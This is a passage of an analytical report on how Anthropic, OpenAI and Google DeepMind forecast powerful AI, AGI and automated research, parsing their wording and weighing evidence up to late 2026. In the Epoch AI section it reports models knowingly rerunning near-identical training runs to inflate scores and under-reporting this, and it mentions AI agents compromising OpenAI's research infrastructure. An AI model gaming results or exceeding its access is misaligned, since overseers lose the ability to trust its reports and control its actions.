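A third wording limits how far apart these readings can be. Near the start of the submission, Anthropic wrote without any hedge that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends on 20 January 2029. Greenblatt suggests that this implies a chance of maybe 80% by then. The lognormal curve from the previous section, measured from the day of the submission, can be fitted to that figure and to the probability each verb implies. If "expect" means a 50% chance by the end of April 2027, that date is the median. If "could" means a 25% chance by then, the median is around the end of 2027. Using "could" instead of "expect" therefore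 halves the chance of arrival by early 2027 but moves the median back by only about eight months.

The submission is the better guide to Anthropic's position because Anthropic sent it to the government. However, Anthropic did not disown the stronger version. Greenblatt found it repeated elsewhere, and he reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed something like it in September 2025. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had noticed that the date became more definite in Anthropic's posts and then largely disappeared from them. The reader guessed that it had become a slightly outdated company position that nobody had officially withdrawn.

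### The date through 2026

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", though it could also be considerably further out. He then went slightly further, giving it "a decent chance" of arriving in one to two years and "a very strong chance" of arriving in the next few. His main reason was that AI's abilities had improved smoothly for a decade as developers added computing power and training tasks. He thought future progress would probably be faster than this trend implied, because AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and so speeding up work on the next models. In a footnote he added that he expected many of the technology's effects to take a few years longer than the technology itself.

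Soon afterwards, Amodei gave Patel explicit odds in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He put the probability that a "country of geniuses in a data center", his nickname for powerful AI, would exist within ten years at 90% or more. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. If that is a median, it falls between early 2028 and early 2029, one to two years later than the date in the web post. He might instead have meant that he was only half-confident in the hunch, which would imply about the same median. He also recalled having written that powerful AI would come "in 2026, maybe 2027", which is firmer than what he had written, and added that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

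Patel objected that Anthropic was not spending as if it believed the date. A country of geniuses would be worth trillions of dollars a year, he argued, so a company that expected one soon should buy all the computing power it could get. Amodei replied that customers would take time to adopt even a brilliant system, and that buyers must reserve data centres a year or two ahead. If Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and its revenue was only $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt. He said the same would happen if the geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. This is a good explanation for caution, but it shows that Anthropic does not consider its own date firm enough to risk bankruptcy on.

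In May, Anthropic published a paper built around two scenarios for 2028. Because 2028 is a scenario date, this report does not list it as a forecast. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that if the scaling laws, the observed link between computing power and ability, hold "for only a year or two longer", "we are likely to get" powerful AI. This statement is conditional, so a forecaster who doubts that the scaling laws will hold could accept it and still have a much later median date for powerful AI's arrival.

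Anthropic's statements in the autumn were about the speed of AI progress. In September Amodei called AI's exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). In early November the company stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, meeting the threshold requires that overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI is a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. Faster progress makes an early arrival of powerful AI more likely, but the threshold doesn't specify a date for it.

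Coded by the procedure in the previous section, the dated statements give these entries:

| Statement | Key words | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, October 2024 | "could come as early as" | Possible from 2026; no median |
| Submission, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as" | Possible from late 2026 or 2027; no median |
| Submission, March 2025 | "will be built" | Very likely by 20 January 2029 |
| Web post, March 2025 | "we expect" | Median or mode between late 2026 and early 2027 |
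| Essay, January 2026 | "decent chance" | Some chance by January 2028; very likely within a few years |
| Interview, early 2026 | "50/50" | Median between early 2028 and early 2029 |
| Essay, June 2026 | "likely" | More likely than not by some point between mid-2027 and mid-2028, if the scaling laws hold |

Most summaries use the web post's entry, which is also the earliest and the only one that gives early 2027 as the expected time.

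### Greenblatt's test

Greenblatt published his analysis in November 2025, when nobody had said what would count as Anthropic being wrong. He inferred from Amodei's long definition that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- automate AI research fully or almost fully, so that AI progress without human help is at least about as fast as it would be with human labour
- do virtually all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory in most of the relevant scientific fields
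- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter of such work in the United States at once

He would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, which is a generous reading of "early 2027". The first test matters most, because staff at AI companies should be able to tell whether they are still needed for their own research. If a system passed the first test but failed the other two, people could still dispute whether the prediction had come true.

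Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. To show why, he worked backwards from an arrival in March 2027, compressing the timeline in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length. On that path, AI would have to make research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026 and five times as productive by September. It would have to automate their work completely by December, and the rest of AI research by February 2027. He expected AI in December 2026 to be closer to what this path required for March 2026, usually completing tasks that take an engineer about a day.

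The main evidence was METR's trend, which, extended to the end of 2026, gave a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% reliability and 3 hours at 80%, far short of full automation. He also thought the trend overstated the models' abilities, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work inside a company and METR compares models with good engineers rather than the best ones. Automated engineering would not bring powerful AI immediately, either. He estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only 70%, because research also needs computing power and good ideas. Getting from automated engineering to powerful AI could take one to four years.

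Greenblatt had some sympathy for one reply. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do software engineering on its own, and by late 2025 it was fairly good at it, so another eighteen months might be enough to automate the rest. On this view, METR's trend was too short to rely on. Results from 2026 gave this reply some support. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. Models reached 3 hours at 80% reliability in April, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). That was eight months ahead of Greenblatt's extrapolation.

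By then Greenblatt had raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He had been most wrong about large software projects whose results are easy to check. He had expected models' time horizon on these to be about 4 times their horizon on METR's tasks, but it was about 20 times. He still found the models' judgement poor, and thought it was improving more slowly than their other skills.

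He did not publish a figure to replace the 6%, but his revision implies an upper limit. Powerful AI has to pass the first test, so its chance by mid-2027 can't exceed the chance of automated AI research by then, which must be below his figure for the end of 2028. According to his original post, he would have raised the 6% to perhaps 15% if AI had been on the fast path in June 2026. Both posts came before METR's November study of Anthropic's pace, which led several other forecasters to bring their dates forward.

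AI companies' forecasting record is a reason not to dismiss the date altogether. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt judged that this had not come true, while Amodei told Patel it had happened at Anthropic and many of its customers. Todd compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen. If a two-year forecast slipped in the same proportion, which is a big assumption, an arrival date of March 2027 would become a range from March 2027 to March 2031.

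### Powerful AI compared with SAR and TED-AI

On a strict reading, powerful AI is at least as demanding as TED-AI. In the long version, the system does everything a person could do at a computer, and does it better than the most capable humans, which is hard to distinguish from the TED-AI standard of beating top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The long version also adds millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed, whereas TED-AI requires only enough capacity to do a tenth of the remote jobs at once. Amodei seems to have had this strict reading in mind in January 2026, when he wrote of AI "more capable than everyone" in one to two years.

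The looser reading relies on the short version, which only requires the system to match prize-winners in most disciplines and work "much like a highly capable employee would". Such a system could be poor at law or running a business, and so fail the TED-AI test. It would probably still be close to a SAR, because computer science is one of the disciplines on Anthropic's list.

Greenblatt placed powerful AI halfway between a SAR and the Superhuman Remote Worker, a milestone from the *AI 2027* forecasts that covers remote jobs in general. He used the older definition of a SAR, which is harder to meet, so the gap between a SAR and powerful AI should be larger under the newer definition.

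Anthropic attached its March 2025 date to the short version, which favours the looser reading for that date. But the submission also includes the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and refers readers to the essay with the long version. Greenblatt acknowledged that the forecast might be for the start of a range of abilities and that the essay might describe the middle or top of it, but he thought it would be misleading of Anthropic to mean that without saying so. When comparing plans, it is safest to treat the March 2025 date as a forecast of something above SAR and no higher than TED-AI, and the January 2026 statements as forecasts of TED-AI.

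How much this matters depends on how quickly a SAR would lead to broader ability. If Mowshowitz is right that TED-AI would follow quickly, both readings give nearly the same date. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds the opposing view plausible but has not settled on it. On that view, AI research might speed up greatly while other fields wait for data that only slow real-world work can provide. Even the looser version of powerful AI could then come years after a SAR, because its list of disciplines includes biology.

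### How much of the definition AI met by December 2026

Mathematics is the clearest success. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, and it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, as Todd reports. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey had not expected AI to solve such a problem until about 2054. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September. AI can therefore prove unsolved theorems, which is one of Amodei's examples of what powerful AI could do.

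AI is further along in software than in most fields, but its performance is uneven. In early 2026 Greenblatt gave models two large projects whose results were easy to check. He judged that the models completed 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was low quality. On a hard AI research task, the same setup made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mainly because the models were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them. That is well short of a prize-winner's level, though newer models have come out since.

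Models largely met the interface property before Anthropic wrote it down, since they could already click, type and browse. For autonomy, the evidence supports "hours" for software tasks in general, and "weeks" only where the AI can repeatedly check and correct its own work.

AI had not passed the first of Greenblatt's tests by November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, but speeding up a research staff is different from replacing it. Lifland and colleagues, among the more bullish forecasters, still forecast a SAR for the following year. Todd found no large effects on employment or economic output, but this is weak evidence about what AI can do, since Amodei expects such effects to lag by years.

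AI therefore met part of the short definition by December 2026 and much less of the long one. Most of what was missing is the kind of work Amodei told Patel he was least sure about, such as writing a novel or discovering something like the gene-editing method CRISPR, where nobody can quickly check whether the result is good.

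## OpenAI's dates for superintelligence and an automated researcher

OpenAI replaced its milestone, while Anthropic kept its own and varied the wording of the date. In the livestream *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (28 October 2025), a viewer asked when AGI would happen. Altman replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded". He thought setting a goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 was more useful than looking for a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone.

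Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the change by saying that people at the company had once imagined AGI as a single point in time, but progress had turned out to be more continuous. Beating people at chess and Go, speaking in natural language and solving maths problems had each seemed an obvious milestone on the way to AGI. He now treated such achievements as rough signs of how many years were left.

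### Two targets

In the same livestream, Pachocki set out OpenAI's internal schedule. The company aimed to have AI "research interns" by September 2026, which would use a lot of computing power to meaningfully speed up its researchers. It aimed to have a "fully automated AI researcher", able to deliver larger research projects on its own, by March 2028. He said OpenAI planned around these dates but might be quite wrong about them. Altman called both dates plausible but added that the company had "set goals and missed them miserably before".

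Both dates are targets. The word "plausible" implies only that the speakers thought the chance of success was more than negligible. Because a target can be ambitious or cautious, the median date could be before or after March 2028.

The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* correctly described the dates as aims. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* promised "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028" in its headline, although the article quoted Altman expressing reluctance to define AGI. Anyone who took dates from the headline would have recorded an AGI date that Altman had avoided giving.

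OpenAI later restated the 2028 target in weaker terms. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) gave their "internal belief" in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem" with its own researchers. The word "may" makes this a possibility rather than a forecast. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) kept the date, reported "strong progress" and described an automated researcher that works under human supervision.

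### Superintelligence within ten years

Pachocki also said in the livestream that superintelligence was possibly less than a decade away, meaning before October 2035. This is a statement of possibility, like OpenAI's "this decade" in 2023 and Altman's "a few thousand days" in 2024. October 2035 is almost six years past the end of 2029, but the later date doesn't show that OpenAI had become less optimistic, because anything that could arrive by 2029 could also arrive by 2035.

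Pachocki's definition is also easier to meet than the AI Futures Project's. He meant systems "smarter than all of us on a large number of critical axes", whereas an ASI must excel at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system superhuman at mathematics, programming and chemistry but poor at law and management might be superintelligent by his definition, yet it would not even qualify as TED-AI. He said in the same session that AI had already surpassed people on multiple axes, but he didn't specify which axes are critical or how many more are needed, and the time left until his superintelligence depends on both.

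Six weeks later, Altman went much further. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), a post for the company's anniversary, he wrote that "in ten more years" he believed OpenAI was "almost certain to build superintelligence". This is a forecast, and it says something about a late percentile, whereas the Superalignment deadline was evidence about an early one. The lognormal curve from that calculation can turn it into a rough median:

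median wait = 10 years ÷ e^(z × sigma)

Here z is 1.28 if "almost certain" means 90%, and 1.64 if it means 95%.

| Meaning of "almost certain" | Median if sigma is 0.5 | Median if sigma is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | early 2031 | autumn 2028 |
| 95% | spring 2030 | late 2027 |

Late 2027 is hard to believe, because it would put Altman's median for superintelligence before OpenAI's target for an automated researcher. The other three results suggest a median between 2028 and 2031. That range assumes he meant "almost certain" literally in a post that also served to promote the company. He didn't define superintelligence in the post, and he was predicting that OpenAI itself would build it. If he thought a competitor might build it first, his median for anyone building it would be earlier.

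Pachocki returned to the subject in September 2026 without giving a year. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote of "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He thought that if AI development continued on its current path, the next few years would probably bring further jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones. Progress at that rate would make an early arrival more likely.

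Coded by the same procedure as Anthropic's statements, OpenAI's give these entries:

| Statement | Key words | Kind | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern, October 2025 | "by September of next year" | Target | September 2026; no median |
| Automated researcher, October 2025 | "our goal is by March of 2028" | Target | March 2028; no median |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 (Pachocki) | "it is possible" | Possibility | Possible by October 2035; no median |
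| Superintelligence, December 2025 (Altman) | "almost certain" | Forecast | Very likely by December 2035; median roughly 2028 to 2031 if that means at least 90% |
| AI's share of research, June 2026 | "may have a significant fraction" | Possibility | Possible by March 2028; no median |

### The research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal on time. It defined a research intern as AI that can do clearly specified research tasks with people directing it, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, had reported the few-days standard in March, so OpenAI did not make it up after seeing the results. But the emphasis had changed since October 2025, when Pachocki described interns by how much they would speed up OpenAI's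 researchers.

The most widely reported figure compares agents' running time with human working time. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. An agent that runs all night on a failed experiment adds as much to this figure as one that runs all night and solves the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

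The running time also shows that the June wording commits OpenAI to little. Agents accounted for 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, or 76%. By that count, AI was already doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research in August 2026, 19 months before the date Altman and Pachocki gave.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, when it could determine the outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This is consistent with the definition, because an intern works under human direction. The results are weaker evidence that agents can handle tasks of a few days, because OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. The intervention figure also doesn't distinguish one-line corrections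 from help without which the agent would have failed.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a taxonomy from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output in every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because planning would be a small share even if agents made every decision. It can take one sentence to choose an experiment and thousands of lines of code to run it. OpenAI gave better evidence when it wrote that people still set the priorities, choose which ideas to follow up, and make the decisions about scaling, pausing and deploying systems.

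OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these metrics. In August, for example, researchers who ran experiments ran a record number on average, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot. As agents take over the tasks that are easiest to automate, the remaining ones increasingly limit the speed of the whole process.

### Epoch AI's test of independent research

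In October, Epoch AI published InnovationEval, a test of whether a model could complete a whole research project by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a longer report by Owen with the same title. The test requires a model to invent a training technique and compares the result with a technique from a recent human paper that the model has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

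Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when scores were compared after similar training times, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's figure is 35% on a more generous assessment, but its technique made training much slower. Sol seems to have made its small improvement by copying methods it already knew.

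Both models exaggerated their results. When they were making little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would make a useless method look better. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol didn't mention them, so a person would have to check all of their work.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also failed to match the SDPO paper, even though they showed signs of having memorised details of it. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

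The test covers one technique and a few models, and it compares their results with SDPO, a successful human method. Many human projects never produce a useful method, so an ordinary researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short of SDPO. The percentages therefore don't show how the models compare with a typical OpenAI researcher. Owen and Bye also stress that the scores are changing quickly, and they think recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

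OpenAI's announcement and Epoch AI's results are compatible because they cover different things. OpenAI measured how much its staff use agents on work that people choose and supervise, while Epoch AI measured what one model can discover when it has to work alone, choosing the idea, running the experiments and interpreting the results.

A third study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), measured people and AI working together. It randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. So the model that failed to invent a better technique by itself was very useful to people with a well-defined problem. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*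 similarly lists a lack of creativity and judgement among agents' current limitations.

### Whether the March 2028 researcher is a SAR

OpenAI's 2028 system would be a SAR only if it were worth more to a company than the world's best human researchers. None of OpenAI's descriptions of the system use this test, though some come closer to it than others.

The October 2025 description is among the more demanding, because the system is "fully automated" and delivers larger projects autonomously. But delivering a project is different from choosing it. An AI could work for three months on a senior scientist's assignment and return with a good result, yet lack the research taste that a SAR needs. It could also be a competent but ordinary researcher, and a company might want thousands of those without being willing to give up its best people for them.

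In March 2026, according to Heaven, Pachocki envisioned "a whole research lab in a data center". That is closer to a SAR, since a lab normally chooses its own projects. The June plan was much less demanding, since AI that does a significant fraction of the research alongside people could be far below a SAR.

The September phrase "under human supervision" doesn't rule out a SAR, because a company could have a SAR and still supervise it for safety. Pachocki gives this kind of reason for human involvement, writing that the main difficulty in automating AI research is to do it in a way that keeps people part of the process and leaves the future in humanity's hands.

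If OpenAI's researchers in March 2028 still supply ideas and judgement that the AI lacks, the AI is not a SAR, but it could be one if they only check that it is safe. Altman and Pachocki mention both roles, since they want people to set direction and contribute "taste" as well as values and care. They present this partly as the future they want, so it isn't a clear prediction that AI will lack taste.

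For comparisons, the safest reading of OpenAI's March 2028 target is a system above AC and no higher than SAR. The date is later than the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast for a SAR, even though on this reading OpenAI's milestone is no harder. Both organizations can be sincere, because the forecast is for whichever company gets there first and the target is for OpenAI alone.

OpenAI could also miss the target because it chooses to delay, since it says it will slow or stop development of systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

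Restricting one model doesn't necessarily delay the wider research programme, though. In August, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. Computing power for that class of models fell by a further 59% in a week, but about 85% of the computing power Astra lost went to other models. A broader slowdown would be more likely to push back the 2028 date. Pachocki hopes for one, and expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until companies share safety standards.

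### OpenAI's definitions of AGI

Altman has complained that AGI is an overloaded term, and his own company's definition can be read in two ways. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is a lower bar than TED-AI's "virtually all", but economically valuable work includes physical jobs such as nursing and bricklaying, which TED-AI leaves out. On a strict reading that counts these jobs, the charter's AGI may need capable robots and could arrive after TED-AI, but if only work at a computer counts, it should arrive earlier.

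OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, a major investor, used other tests for AGI because money and legal rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached it. According to the blog monkfrom.earth, the original 2019 clause would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI's board declared that it had reached AGI. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. Whether AI meets that threshold depends on prices, competition and customers as well as its abilities. A popular assistant might earn that much without being able to do AI research, while a SAR that OpenAI used only for its own work would earn nothing directly.

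In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, according to terms quoted in Simon Willison's history of the clause (Willison 2026, which covers changes up to April). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue also depended on the panel (TechRepublic, *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*). The 2030 date is a limit on legal rights, so it doesn't belong in a table of AGI forecasts.

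That arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement intended to give both companies more certainty. According to monkfrom.earth, Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 and its capped share of revenue through 2030, and those payments are not tied to AGI.

OpenAI still uses the term "AGI" elsewhere. In its June plan, it promises everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", apparently a very capable assistant, and refers to a "post-AGI world", but gives neither a threshold nor a date. When OpenAI published its two September posts on recursive self-improvement (RSI), Willison (2026) suggested in *Research acceleration* that RSI was "their new AGI". The comparison is apt because OpenAI wrote that it doesn't yet know how to reach "full RSI" safely but didn't explain what would count as full.

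## Google DeepMind's dates for three versions of AGI

OpenAI has mostly stopped giving dates for AGI. People at Google DeepMind still give them, but for different versions of AGI. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the laboratory's Chief AGI Scientist, gives a probability for "Minimal AGI". Demis Hassabis, another co-founder and now its chair, expects a much more capable system in two to three years. In April 2025 a team that included Legg published a safety plan for "Exceptional AGI", which the team thought plausible by 2030.

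### Legg's Minimal AGI

Legg helped to create the confusion he is now trying to clear up. He coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001, unaware that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 paper, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recount. He now divides it in two. He explained the division to the presenter Hannah Fry in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast episode from 11 December 2025. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarises his scale:

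- Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.
- Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is beyond both. Legg is also an author of a paper on this step, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, who describe ASI informally as more capable than large organisations of people.

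Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI has two parts. The system must pass a suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people then spend months searching for weak points, with full access to every detail of the system, and must find none. The required level of skill is low, but the system must meet it consistently, so a machine that was brilliant at mathematics would fail if it couldn't do one thing that most people can.

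This is close to the state of AI in late 2026, which meets parts of the top of Legg's scale but not yet all of the bottom. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements that include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum speed-ups, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Very few people could do either. Yet when Legg, Hassabis and Google's James Manyika launched a platform for essays on AGI in September, they wrote that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, though they expected the gaps to close soon. Legg also told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

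Legg has linked human-level AI with 2028 for many years. *Lessons from Shane Legg* dates his first forecast of this kind to 2001, while other accounts date it to 2009. The predicted year has stayed stable, but "human-level AI" could mean either minimal or full AGI, so he may not have been predicting the same thing throughout.

In December 2025 Shane Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and said it could arrive in roughly two years, which suggests that "by 2028" meant by the end of 2027. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

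The rise of 15 percentage points understates the change in his view, because nearly a year without minimal AGI should by itself have lowered his estimate. On the lognormal curve used for OpenAI's deadline, a 50% chance in December 2025 would have dropped to 47% by late November 2026 if sigma is 0.5, or to 36% if it is 1. Something other than the passing of time therefore raised his estimate by 18 to 29 points. The same curve puts his new median between late August and late October 2027.

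He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Counting from the end of 2027, that puts full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. If he still expects the same gap, his November estimate moves these dates only a few months earlier, but he may have shortened the gap too.

### Hassabis's AGI and the Einstein test

Hassabis uses "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026 he told *The Wall Street Journal*, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or between October 2028 and October 2029. He attached no probability to this forecast, so it could be the period when he thinks arrival is most likely or a range around his median.

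Hassabis's earlier dates are harder to establish because news outlets disagree about them. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, and two months later that it would take three to five years, give or take a year. Those two statements are compatible, since both allow for arrival as late as the spring or summer of 2031. His forecast did change in October, four months later, when the start of his range moved from mid-2029 to October 2028 and the end from mid-2031 to October 2029.

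Hassabis's date could apply to either of two versions of AGI, depending on how one reads "the full range of human cognitive abilities". The phrase could mean every type of ability, at an ordinary level. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and most people have all ten. On this reading, Hassabis's AGI would be much like Legg's minimal AGI. The phrase could also mean everything that any human mind has achieved, which is Legg's full AGI.

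The test Hassabis has proposed supports the second reading. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Most people, including most physicists, could not pass this test. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a version with a cut-off of 1901, in which the system must produce Einstein's 1905 papers. This version is harder in one respect, because the system has to discover special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905 and which a system with the 1911 cut-off could read about.

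If used to decide whether a forecast has come true, the test could produce both false negatives and false positives. Testers would have to remove every trace of later physics from the training data, and a system could fail because the remaining text was too little to train a capable model. A system that passed would have shown extraordinary originality in physics, but could still be bad at managing a team or learning a new game. The test is most useful as a sign of how much Hassabis demands of AGI. AI's recent mathematical results don't meet that standard, because solving a problem someone else has posed is different from finding a new theory.

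### The levels behind Exceptional AGI

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, took their milestone from *Levels of AGI*, a framework that Google DeepMind presented in 2023. It grades systems by how well they perform compared with people, and separately by whether they are narrow or general. Level 0 is no AI, and Level 1, "Emerging", is where the framework put chatbots such as the early ChatGPT. The blog Zbigatron reproduces the higher levels:

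| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4, Virtuoso, which Shah and colleagues renamed Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans |

To be an Exceptional AGI, a system has to reach Level 4 on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

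The words "skilled adults" matter as much as the percentile. If, for example, 2% of adults can program, a system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults would program better than 99% of all adults, namely the 98% who can't program and half of the 2% who can. A system at the 99th percentile of skilled adults would outperform 99.98% of all adults.

Burnell and colleagues use a different comparison group, a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. One of their example profiles is a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. Such a system might still fall short of Exceptional AGI, because a sample of 1,000 ordinary adults might include no professional physicist. They warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full scope of human abilities. Another example profile, a system above the sample's median in every faculty, is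 closer to Legg's minimal AGI.

Google DeepMind's papers also use two thresholds for "ASI". *Levels of AGI* defines it as a general system at Level 5, meaning one that outperforms every individual human. This is about as demanding as TED-AI. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to be more capable than a large organisation.

### Why "plausible by 2030" is not a median

Shah and colleagues write that they are "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI systems will arrive, but find it plausible that this will happen by 2030. They do not use Anthropic's definition of powerful AI. Later in the paper, they define "short timelines" as Exceptional AGI arriving before the end of the decade, and say that a broad range of timelines, including short ones, is plausible.

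The team needed this assumption to choose which safety research to do. With most technologies, developers can wait for harm to appear and then fix its causes, but this doesn't work for harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. So the team concentrated on what it calls "anytime" measures, which developers could quickly add to the AI systems they already build, and left slower theoretical work out of the plan. That choice makes sense even if arrival by 2030 is fairly unlikely.

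A plausible date can be far from a forecaster's median. In one of the forecasts they review, from 2022, Ajeya Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, with a median of 2040. Someone with her views could reasonably have agreed that 2030 was plausible, and a coder who recorded 2030 as that person's median would be ten years too early. Like OpenAI's "could arrive this decade", the word "plausible" is also consistent with much earlier medians.

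The team also had practical reasons for looking five years ahead, to 2030. It could make reasonably informed estimates of computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency over that period, and longer plans are difficult in such a fast-moving field. It expected the current approach to building AI to continue after 2030. Since the year partly reflects the limits of the team's evidence, it is a mistake to read it as an arrival date.

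The team's argument for uncertainty is mostly sound. The forecasts it reviews have medians ranging from 2040 to beyond 2060, for slightly different milestones. The team also cites Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding about experts, but the forecasts disagree enough to support the argument without it.

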